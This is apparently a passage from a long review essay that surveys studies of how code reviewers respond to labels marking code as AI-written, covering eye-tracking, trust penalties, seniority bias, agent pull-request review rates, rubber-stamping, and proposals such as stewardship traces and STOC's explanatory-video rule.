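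An eye tracker records fixations (pauses of more than a fifth of a second on one spot) and saccades (the jumps between them). Total fixation time shows how long someone looked at a passage. Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by the length of the jumps, because people make short jumps when they read closely and long ones when they skim.

Reviewers looked at the code for an estimated 39% longer when it had a label, with a 95% interval from 9% to 75% (0.33 on a log scale, interval 0.09 to 0.56). The effect varied by passage and was negligible for code that took little time to review. For six lines with nested conditions, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15, or 33%. For the 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. These figures for single passages are rough because people's reading speeds differed a lot.

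The jumps stayed about the same length, with an estimated effect of 0.01 (interval −0.07 to 0.10), so any change in the average was probably no more than about 10%. Many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that these reviewers took more time without being more thorough.

That conclusion relies heavily on jump length. A reviewer who reads a difficult function twice at the same pace has examined it more carefully, but their average jump length doesn't change. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. This doesn't prove that looking longer helps, since someone who has spotted a bug will naturally keep looking at it. Counting how many of the planted faults each person found could have helped settle the matter, but Khojah and colleagues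 didn't do this, and they told participants that they would not assess performance.

Besides stating that an AI had written the code, the label gave the tool, the time and the prompt, and marked where the passage began and ended. The code editor highlighted both the label and the code below it. Reviewers may have looked longer because the highlighting caught their attention, or because they were checking the code against the prompt. A line such as "Assisted-by: LLM" in a commit message neither highlights the code nor includes the prompt, so it may have a much smaller effect.

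Khojah and colleagues compared looking times only within the seven passages. Reviewers had at most ten minutes per file, so spending extra seconds on a labelled passage could have left them less time for the rest of the file.

### What reviewers looked for

Twelve of the 32 reviewers said they applied different criteria to the labelled code, depending on what they expected from AI. Those who trusted AI more expected the logic to be right and looked for poor style or inconsistency with the rest of the code, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One developer explained that ordinary tests tend to catch human mistakes, but AI-written code may pass them and still be logically wrong.

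Two reviewers who see the same label can therefore look for different faults, and at least one of them may be looking for the wrong kind. Participants said that company policies require them to be careful with AI-written code but don't explain how. Khojah and colleagues recommend that companies define the checks. The open-source disclosure policies don't define them either.

The other 20 reviewers reported no change in their approach. One software engineer soon decided that "it's all code" and all needed careful review. Even so, these reviewers tended to glance at the labelled passages for obvious problems. A test manager who trusted AI more than people on logic said he paid labelled code little attention unless he had time to spare, but his eye movements show that he spent longer on it.

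Some reviewers also interpreted the code itself differently depending on the label, which is sensible. A game developer said he would assume a person had a reason for writing something strangely complex, because they had gone to the effort, but he found the same complexity suspicious in an AI-written function.

Fourteen reviewers used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. Seven used it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for, and two did both. One prompt was for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin, but the description inside the function gave Fahrenheit as the output unit. A reviewer could notice the mismatch by comparing the two, although the function's name would also have revealed it.

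The prompt may have been the most useful part of the label, because a reviewer can compare the code with the original request. Khojah and colleagues suggest that tools store prompts outside the code and show them on demand. They add that when an agent has worked through a long conversation, the tool would have to keep the whole conversation, which takes much longer to read than the one-sentence prompts in this experiment.

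Before language models became common, Bertram and colleagues (2020) ran a similar eye-tracking experiment with patches from automatic repair tools, and presented some of the patches as human work. According to Khojah and colleagues, reviewers who thought a machine had made a patch shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. As in the newer study, the length of their eye jumps did not differ significantly. Khojah and colleagues gave their reviewers no tests to look at, so they could not have seen the same shift.

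Relying on the tests is riskier when the same agent wrote both the tests and the code. If the label also covered the tests, the reviewer would at least know this.

### Less trust in people who disclose

Many researchers in the Oxford University Press survey feared that others would think less of their work if they disclosed AI use. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, support that fear with thirteen experiments. These had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, and in every experiment they placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not.

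Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy. People have a sense of the proper way to do a job, and using AI seems to depart from it. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory removed the effect. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and considered AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

People lost even more trust when someone else exposed the AI use than when the author disclosed it. This gives authors a reason to disclose, but only if they are likely to be caught. For example, if exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, an author who puts the chance of exposure below 50% can expect to lose less trust by staying silent. Since undisclosed AI use is hard to detect, a purely self-interested author would often stay silent.

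Lower trust in the author might lead a reviewer to check the work more closely, which is what supporters of disclosure want. But these experiments measured trust in a person, and none of the results show whether people then examined the work more carefully.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, report an experiment closer to code review, in which 1,026 engineers evaluated identical Python code. When the engineers believed the code's author had used AI, they rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. A disclosure rule could therefore lower the ratings of two equally honest contributors by different amounts, even if their code were the same.

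### No detectable penalty at Microsoft

The engineers in that experiment worked at a large Chinese technology company where only 41% had adopted the AI tool. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* that the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted it. Non-adopters lowered their competence ratings by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among adopters. Butler and colleagues wanted to know whether a penalty would appear where almost everyone uses AI.

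In the study, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code at least occasionally. Each piece of code had a fictional author with a randomly assigned title, either Level 1 Engineer or the much more senior Principal Engineer. The commit message ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code".

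The reviewers left comments, then rated the code's quality, readability and security and the author's competence and laziness. They also said whether they would recommend the author for a job. The AI sentence had no detectable effect on any of these ratings or on the number of comments. The estimated effect on competence ratings was −0.034 (95% interval −0.130 to +0.061). The penalty at the Chinese company would be about −0.28 on the same scale, so Butler and colleagues can rule out an average penalty of that size among their reviewers.

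Butler and colleagues prefer the explanation that AI use has become normal at Microsoft, and the results from the Chinese company fit it well. If AI users and non-users at Microsoft had reacted like the adopters and non-adopters at the Chinese company, the average penalty would have been about −0.03, almost exactly what Butler and colleagues found. But only about ten of the Microsoft participants never used AI to write code, which is too few to test whether non-users there react differently.

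Another possibility is that many reviewers didn't notice the sentence, which was plain text at the end of a commit message, without an icon or highlighting. Butler and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had noticed it, so they searched the optional written feedback for mentions of AI. These appeared in 28 of 238 responses (12%) about code with the AI sentence and 7 of 236 (3%) about code with the other sentence. The difference shows that some people noticed the AI sentence, but not how many, since reviewers could notice it without mentioning it.

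The interpretation of this result depends heavily on how many reviewers noticed the sentence. If only 40% did, and each penalized the author by 0.28, the average penalty would be 0.11, which is within Butler and colleagues' interval. The result would then show only that an inconspicuous sentence has little effect. At 60%, the average would be 0.17, outside the interval. Repeating the experiment with a prominent label, or asking reviewers at the end what they remembered, could separate the two explanations.

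Both sentences also mentioned AI, because Butler and colleagues compared a disclosure with an explicit denial. In most projects, a reviewer sees either a disclosure or nothing. A denial might reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have assumed some AI use, or make them wonder why the author mentioned AI at all.

Reviewers' judgement may also depend on whether the label presents AI as the author or as a tool. In an earlier brain-scan experiment, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that software engineers rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-made. That machine supposedly worked alone, as Butler and colleagues note, whereas the sentence in their own study presented AI as a tool and left a human author responsible. If this explains the studies' different results, reviewers who are comfortable with "AI-assisted" code may still object to an agent's pull request that no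 person has read. Repair tools have also improved greatly since 2020, so some of the distrust in the older experiment may be out of date.

### A bias against junior authors

The author's title did change the ratings at Microsoft. When the author had the senior title, reviewers rated the author's competence 0.178 higher and the overall effectiveness of identical code 0.148 higher. They found the code less readable and less secure when its supposed author was a Level 1 engineer. Senior and junior reviewers showed the same bias. The title appeared beside the author's name and photo at the top of the page, so its effect doesn't show that reviewers also noticed the less conspicuous sentence about AI.

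Projects that respond to unreliable AI labels by relying on what they know about the contributor, as Ghostty does with vouching, risk the same bias. Past work is evidence about a contributor, and a title may be too, but reviewers in this experiment let the title affect their view of code they could read for themselves. The study compared titles at opposite ends of the career ladder, so a one-level difference would probably matter less.

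The title changed the reviewers' ratings but not how many comments they left. Butler and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study of students by Yabesi and colleagues (2024), in which an author's seniority affected how long the students spent on a pull request but not how they rated its quality. An experimenter who measures only ratings, comments or reading time therefore can't assume that the other two changed too.

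### Switching to the "human" patch

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), each reviewer saw four real security flaws in Java programs, with two possible patches for each, and picked the better patch. After the reviewers had chosen, the experimenters told them that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them change their choices. In fact, GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other.

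The analysis covers 93 people, 79 of them Master's students and 14 of them professionals. These are the numbers who switched:

| Supposed author of the patch they had picked | Students | Professionals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| A language model | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

Participants were almost three times as likely to abandon a patch after being told that a language model wrote it as after being told that a human did. Some would have switched anyway because they had a second chance to look. The 6% who dropped a patch attributed to a human give a rough estimate of how many, so the AI attribution may have caused about 11 in 100 participants to switch.

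The professionals showed no difference, but there were only four switches, and with 28 decisions in each group, the true difference could be as large as the one among students. If the result holds, it might mean that experienced reviewers trust their own reading of the code.

In 271 of 372 explanations of their final choice (73%), participants didn't mention the supposed author, and only discussed the patches or gave no clear reason. They still switched their choice in 9% of those cases, compared with 19% when they mentioned the author. In another 36 explanations, participants said the authorship information had made no difference, and none of them had switched. Others admitted to a bias, including one who preferred the human expert's patch because they couldn't tell how well someone had prompted the model.

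That participant has a point, because a reviewer who can't judge two patches can reasonably prefer the one whose author probably understood the program. In this experiment, however, the AI label made reviewers more suspicious and changed their verdicts even though there were no defects to find. All the patches had passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that each one fixed the flaw without changing the program's other behavior.

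The order of events may also have strengthened the effect. When an experimenter reveals new information and immediately asks people whether they want to reconsider, they can easily assume that the information should matter. In ordinary code review, a label is visible from the start and may affect how the reviewer reads the code. Showing the label only after a first verdict would keep it from biasing the first reading, but would also prevent the reviewer from using it to decide what to check.

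### More bugs fixed when people knew

No published experiment appears to have compared how many defects reviewers find in the same code with and without an AI label. The nearest is a debugging study, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java programs with faulty code written by GitHub Copilot. Half of them knew from the start that Copilot had written the code. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realized.

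Each person had 20 minutes per program to check the code and repair it. Across the three programs there were 12 bugs.

| Average result | Told that Copilot wrote the code | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Time looking at the screen content, per program | 254 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Use of Copilot, per program | 11.2 times | 6.1 times |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 |

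The informed group fixed about 6.9 of the 12 bugs, and the other group about 5.4 (p = 0.042). The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

The study by Tang and colleagues is the best evidence so far that knowing about AI involvement can help people deal with defects. They suggest that the participants who knew had a better idea of which problems to expect and concentrated on the prompts, which were visible as comments in the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to building and running coding agents, treats the study as strong evidence for showing reviewers where code came from.

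"Strong" overstates the evidence from one experiment with 28 people and a p-value just below the usual threshold. Greater use of Copilot may also explain some of the informed group's better result. Participants were allowed to use Copilot for repairs, and the informed group used it nearly twice as often, perhaps because they had just heard about it, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.093). If Copilot did help to fix its own bugs, a reviewer who only reads a diff would not get that part of the gain.

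Repairing code also differs from reviewing it. Tang and colleagues' participants could run the programs, step through them in a debugger and rewrite whatever they disliked. They had two hours in a laboratory and knew their task was to find and fix problems. A maintainer with many pull requests waiting may not want to spend 23% more time on one of them, even if a label suggests it.

All the code participants had to check contained bugs, so extra suspicion was always justified. In a real project, much of the labelled code is sound. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will also reject good changes, or delay them with needless questions.

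### Telling suspicion from better detection

An experiment can separate suspicion from skill if it includes both faulty and sound code. Suppose reviewers see 100 faulty changes and 100 sound ones, and an AI label affects them in one of two ways:

| Reviewers | Faulty changes rejected | Sound changes rejected | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a label | 50 | 10 | 1.28 |
| Label makes them stricter | 67 | 20 | 1.28 |
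| Label helps them spot faults | 67 | 10 | 1.72 |

The last column is a standard measure from signal detection theory of how well someone can tell two kinds of item apart:

*d*′ = *z*(share of faulty changes rejected) − *z*(share of sound changes rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. The stricter reviewers have the same *d*′ as the unlabelled group because they have only lowered their threshold for rejecting a change. They stop 17 more faulty changes but turn away 10 more sound ones. That trade-off may suit payment code but may not suit a project that depends on volunteers.

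Huang and colleagues found that reviewers rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-written. The rejection rate alone can't show whether the reviewers applied a stricter threshold, were better at finding faults, or simply disliked machines.

Researchers already know how to count the defects that code reviewers find. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 practitioners reviewed code with or without an automatically generated review, and the researchers separately measured the bugs found, the time taken and the reviewers' confidence. The paper also summarizes an earlier experiment in which 11 practitioners and students found more bugs in less time when a tool showed them what a change would affect. Reviewers can therefore find more bugs without spending more time, and a record that directs them to the right place might shorten a review.

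In another of the experiments it summarizes, which changed only the order of the files, reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they opened first. If an AI label leads reviewers to open the labelled files first, they could find more of the bugs in those files and fewer in the rest of the change, without deciding to review differently.

Butler and colleagues may already have much of the data for such a test. Three of their four pieces of code contained planted bugs, eight in total, so the 447 engineers had 3,576 chances to point one out, about half of them in code with the AI sentence. The researchers counted the comments but did not match them to the bugs. Someone would have to read each comment and decide whether it identified a planted bug, another real problem or a matter of taste. Some participants left no comments even on faulty code until the researchers began requiring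 at least one, so the lack of a comment would not always mean that the engineer had overlooked the bug.

Matching comments to bugs would be more informative than counting comments. Two reviewers who each leave three comments have the same count, even if one found three bugs and the other objected to three variable names. Matching could still miss an effect if few reviewers noticed the label. A new experiment would need a label that reviewers are sure to see, and planted defects in both the labelled and unlabelled parts of a change. If only the labelled code had planted defects, the experiment might record a gain there and overlook an equal loss in the unlabelled code.

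*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends testing whether reviewers catch planted defects and warns that people may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. The eye-tracking study can't show how reviewers would respond to a label after seeing it every day for months, because its participants saw labels in two of four files during a single hour.

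## Review of AI-written work in practice

Reviewers in public repositories regularly handle openly AI-written changes outside any experiment. Many agents open pull requests from their own accounts or sign their commits, so researchers can track how maintainers respond. Researchers can't see how carefully anyone read the code, so they count comments and approvals and measure waiting times, each of which can have several explanations.

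### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and 23% had reviews only from AI tools. A person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

Some of this neglect comes from the projects rather than from how they treat agents. When Duma and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and by people within the same repositories, they found much smaller differences:

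| | Opened by agents | Opened by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed ones with AI reviewers only | 58% | 53% |
| Reviewed ones with human reviewers only | 8% | 25% |
| Reviewed ones with both | 34% | 22% |
| All pull requests with any human reviewer | 30% | 31% |

The last row is calculated from the counts behind the other rows, as (552 + 2,344)/9,616 for agents and (920 + 798)/5,574 for people. Human-only review was three times as common for people's pull requests, mainly because AI reviewers more often joined the humans on agents' pull requests. Humans took part in review about equally often in both groups.

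On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. When these instructions and commands to other automated tools are excluded, each person who took part left an average of 1.4 comments on an agent's pull request and 2.4 on a human one. The difference could mean that agents' pull requests got less scrutiny, but comment counts are an imperfect measure of scrutiny. Duma and colleagues' method would exclude a comment telling Copilot to add a missing check, even though the reviewer had to read the code to know that the check was missing. The remaining comments also include "LGTM" (looks good to me) and thank-yous, which people can write without reading the code.

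A change with "no recorded review" may still have been read. Duma and colleagues count a change as unreviewed when a maintainer merges it without writing anything, because they can't tell whether the maintainer read the diff. They also don't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a stricter definition of review, counting only formal reviews by a person other than the author. It covers the public repositories of 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. The review rate for pull requests with AI involvement was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for others. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people caused it. The rate for "fleet operators", the heaviest users of agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024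 to below 30%. Their use of agents may not be the cause, since a project may trust its most active developers to merge their own work.

### More discussion of AI-written code

When people do review AI-written code, the discussion runs slightly longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations, reports 11.8% more rounds of exchange than for human-written code. That is roughly a fifth of a round more than the human-written average of about 1.76.

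Agents cause some of the extra rounds. Two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued after the first round of human review, with the agent replying, and this almost never happened with human-written code. An agent that answers every comment with a note and a new commit makes the conversation longer, even if the reviewer doesn't examine the code more closely. The average also covers only conversations with a human reviewer, so it leaves out the many agent pull requests on which nobody commented.

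*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) examined whether openly crediting an AI attracts more scrutiny. It analyzed 14,300 GitHub commits from 2023 to 2025, across 7,393 repositories, whose messages contained AI-related words. In 29.5% of the commits, the developer explicitly credited an AI with producing the work, for example with "generated by Copilot". The rate was 80.5% for commits associated with Claude and 9.0% for those associated with Copilot. Commits with an explicit credit drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, and the tone of the comments stayed neutral.

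The 29.5% is a share of the commits whose messages contain an AI-related word, not the share of AI users who disclose. Kraishan's search missed developers who used AI without mentioning it. Suppose developers make 1,000 commits with AI help, credit the AI in 30, mention it in passing in 70 and leave it out of the other 900. The true disclosure rate is 3%, but a keyword search would find only the 100 commits that mention AI and give a rate of 30%, regardless of how many others leave it out.

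The sample also contains commits that may have involved no AI help. In 64.8% of the sample, the commit message only mentioned a tool, and Kraishan's example, "Adding Copilot support", describes a new feature. Kraishan still counts these commits toward a finding of "widespread AI usage (95.2% of commits)", but that percentage mostly reflects how the search worked.

Kraishan interprets the choice to credit an AI as a social strategy. The tools' defaults may be a simpler explanation for the difference between Claude and Copilot. Claude Code signs its commits unless the user changes a setting, while Copilot's code completions left no signature in those years. Developers who never thought about disclosure would then appear more open about using Claude than about using Copilot.

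The figures on questions and comments come from the 3,239 commits that Kraishan could link to a pull request. Nobody assigned the credits at random, and a commit in which an agent generated a whole feature will probably attract more questions than one that corrects a link in Copilot's documentation, with or without a credit. Kraishan found that the choice of tool predicted the response 20 to 30 times better than the explicit credit did. The method for detecting questions is also loose, because it counted any comment containing a word such as "what" or "when" as a question. The extra questions are consistent with the eye-tracking experiment, in which people looked longer at labelled code, but they can't show that the credit caused anyone to look harder.

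### Approval rates over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
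| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same.

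Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that, as their workload grew, reviewers got used to approving and inspected less. They acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during those months. If the code got better, reviewers were right to approve more often.

Yu and colleagues try to separate the two explanations by looking at comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also reduced their commenting most, and Yu and colleagues argue that people who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. But the number of comments depends on the faults found as well as on effort, so a reviewer who reads a sound change closely has little to write. GitHub also has reviewers choose between approving, requesting changes and only commenting, so someone who approves more often will almost inevitably comment less.

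The longer waits aren't evidence of more careful reading either, since most of the wait may pass before the reviewer opens the pull request. Yu and colleagues suspect that a growing backlog explains the waits. They also report that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the data can hardly separate the effect of growing habit from that of improving agents.

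A second paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* by Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), weakens the case for habituation. It examines the wording of 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. They wrote fewer comments over time, but the average length barely changed, from 17.6 words at the start to 17.5 at the end, and the comments remained about as varied, as technical and as likely to ask for something specific. Reviewers who had stopped paying attention might have written shorter or vaguer comments. This test can't detect the worst case, though, because a reviewer who approves a change without reading it usually leaves no comment to analyze.

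Other data show more human review over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the rate for human pull requests. Both trends can be real, since people may review more of the agents' changes but spend less effort on each.

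According to Agarwal and colleagues, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

None of these studies measures how the same reviewer's approvals or reading time change when more work arrives. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study gained experience and probably faced longer queues, but it doesn't relate approval to the number of pull requests waiting. The claim that volume causes rubber-stamping therefore depends mostly on what reviewers report.

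### How rubber-stamping happens

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know what could produce such conflicting trends. They collected 38,709 blog posts and Reddit threads, had a language model label the content of a random sample of 3,100, and then manually developed a theory of how agents affect review. The theory organizes what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues don't present it as tested. They warn that the texts include vendors' advocacy and that AI may have written some of them.

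Most of these accounts start with a growing volume of work for the same number of reviewers. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) quotes a developer whose team of six reviewers received 30 pull requests a day, or five each. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' sample says a careful review takes 45 minutes. At that rate, each reviewer would spend almost four hours a day on reviews, on top of writing code. A team that can't spare the time has to let the queue grow, turn changes away or read less carefully.

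Both sources probably overstate how common this is. Baltes and colleagues found their 1,154 posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", which people mostly use to complain. However, in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, 57.7% reported a moderate or significant increase in pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

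AI-written code can also discourage close reading because it looks finished even when the logic is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that this polish makes reviewers read less deeply, while skepticism about AI makes them read more deeply. Reviewers who skim also learn less about the code, so they are less able to judge the next change. If that is right, a few busy months could make a team worse at reviewing long after it has cleared the backlog.

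A maintainer who sees a dozen resolved AI comments may wrongly assume that they covered security. *From Code Review to Code Critique (2026)* compares 2,000 AI-written code reviews with human ones. Security accounted for 19.1% of the human feedback but only 2.0% of the AI feedback, while coding standards and best practices made up 30.8% of the AI feedback, more than four times their share of the human feedback. These are shares, so an AI reviewer that wrote many more comments could still raise as many security problems as a person. When AI reviewers did raise security or correctness problems, engineers acted on them about as often as on human comments.

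If the record includes a "human reviewed" box, ticking it can become routine, and making it compulsory can make the record more complete but much less informative. Suppose people properly examine 40 of every 100 changes and tick the box for all of them. If they also tick it for 10% of the other 60, there are 46 ticks, and 87% of them are accurate. If maintainers reject changes with an empty box, people may tick it for 90% of the unexamined changes. There are then 94 ticks, and only 43% are accurate, hardly better than the 40% a maintainer could have assumed without the box.

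### Whether records cause rubber-stamping

A label that only identifies work as AI-written doesn't seem to cause rubber-stamping. The agents' authorship was visible throughout the periods that Yu et al. and Agarwal et al. studied, yet approval rates rose in one study and unreviewed merges became rarer in the other. Because the label stayed the same, it can't explain either change by itself. Within the same repositories, people took part in reviewing agents' and humans' pull requests about equally often.

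An experiment by Singh and colleagues, as reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), provides more direct evidence. Each of 385 developers accepted or rejected a single proposed code revision, which was either correct or incorrect and carried a human or an AI label. The label had no statistically supported effect on which revisions they accepted, but greater complexity led them to accept more incorrect ones. The task was easier than searching a large pull request for faults, but the result gives no sign that an AI label makes people careless.

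The evidence doesn't show that labeling code as AI-written makes reviewers better at rejecting bad code. A label also doesn't reduce the number of changes to review, make polished code easier to judge, or give reviewers more time. Once nearly all the work is labeled, reviewers can't use the label to decide what to read first.

Claims that somebody has already checked the work are more likely to do harm. In *Lacey*, each lawyer assumed that someone else had checked the citations, even though nothing in writing said so. A "human reviewed" box would have given them a better reason to assume it. None of the studies above tests whether such a box makes reviewers less careful. Researchers could test this by showing reviewers the same faulty changes with and without a ticked box and counting the faults they find. If reviewers found fewer faults when the box was ticked, the record would be causing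 some faults to be missed.

Project rules can also affect whether reviewers treat a record as a formality. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample say that people review more carefully when the project holds a person responsible for the result and doesn't accept "the AI did it" as an excuse. They also favor requiring human approval only for important changes. If every small edit needs a signature, reviewers get used to signing without reading.

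### What reviewers ask for instead

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman et al.) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each of them matching questions about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| I approve once I can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
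| I block the change if I can't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership makes me pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| I want a summary of what was generated and what was edited by hand | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| I want a statement from someone who can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written code (65.0%) than for human-written code (52.1%), but less likely to accept them as sufficient, which is reasonable if the agent also wrote the tests. They wanted to work through the important cases themselves.

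The survey's best evidence that reviewers want a contribution record is that some respondents chose a summary of generated and edited parts, but only just over a third did so. The most popular item for AI-written changes was a clear statement of intent and constraints (47.7%), and only 12.6% chose a named maintenance owner. Respondents seem to want someone to state that they understand the change, which naming an owner doesn't do. Rahman and colleagues conclude that declaring AI use or ownership is not enough without evidence that a reviewer can check.

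These are accounts of what people think they do. The respondents say they are much more willing to block AI-written changes, while the reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed approved more of them over time. This may be because the two groups differ. Rahman and colleagues invited thousands of developers and advertised on LinkedIn, so people with strong opinions about AI-written code may have been more likely to answer. People are also more likely to report a difference when asked about human and AI work side by side.

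*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) reports people's answers about which pull requests deserve a review at all. Its 239 respondents appear to be the same as the first paper's, so it adds detail but doesn't independently confirm that paper. Before reviewing an AI-written change, 66.5% wanted the automated tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%).

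Rahman and colleagues also asked whether people would accept a change that had passed its tests without asking for more explanation:

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

AI authorship made the largest difference for code restructuring, where tests can easily miss an accidental change in behavior. It made little difference for security-sensitive code, which hardly anyone would accept without an explanation, whoever wrote it. By their own account, then, these reviewers already sort changes by how much harm a defect could do, and use authorship mostly when the possible harm is moderate. The measured differences may be somewhat too large, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically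 about explanation from a human.

"Disclosure alone is too weak", Rahman and colleagues write. They propose what they call a stewardship trace, which would record:

- what an AI generated
- what a person revised
- which checks someone ran
- which assumptions remain open
- who will maintain the change

This resembles the verification section of ACORN, the checklist for research with agents, with a maintainer added. The open assumptions may be the most useful entry, because they show reviewers what nobody has settled. But contributors gain little by listing their doubts, especially if 43.9% of reviewers would block the change because of one. An agent can also write the whole trace, including the contributor's claim to understand the code.

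If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI-written code without intending to stay involved, 55.6% of respondents would therefore ask the newcomer to show that they understood the code before reviewing it. Only 12.6% would close a pull request that looked like unedited AI output. When judging a newcomer, 82.4% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to the first round of feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile. Respondents may rely on reputation more than they realize, since the engineers at Microsoft rated identical code differently depending on its author's job title.

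The developers in Baltes and colleagues' sample suggest similar tests. Some have the author walk colleagues through the code live. One asked a pull request's authors whether they knew what their code did, and refused to approve it when they didn't. A question about a specific line takes a reviewer a minute to write and can save an hour of reading. Such questions work less well in writing, where a contributor can paste them into a chatbot, as de Icaza found with his review comments.

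### An explanation on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a version of this test for 2027. Every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it requires the video because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The committee also limits each author to five submissions and makes the submissions public, with the authors' names.

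The STOC video requirement is the same whether AI wrote 5% or 95% of a proof, so nobody has to measure the AI's share, and authors have no reason to hide AI use to avoid the requirement. Authors also have to demonstrate their understanding of the proof, which they can't do by disclosing AI use alone. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who published a result with AI help, wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Under the STOC rule, he would have to explain it on camera or show where his understanding stopped, and a reviewer could start reading there.

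An author can still have an AI write the script for a recording, rehearse it and stop the camera when they get stuck. A live conversation would be harder to fake, because the reviewer could ask why a step fails if one condition is removed, but it would take much more of the reviewers' time. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for the previous two editions. Even if each video lasted only ten minutes, watching them all once would take about 278 hours.

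Understanding a proof also doesn't make it correct. Mathematicians have always been able to explain their own flawed proofs confidently, and an author who learned a flawed argument from an AI may do the same. The video can help a reviewer decide whether a paper deserves a close reading and whom to ask about a difficult step, but someone still has to check the proof.
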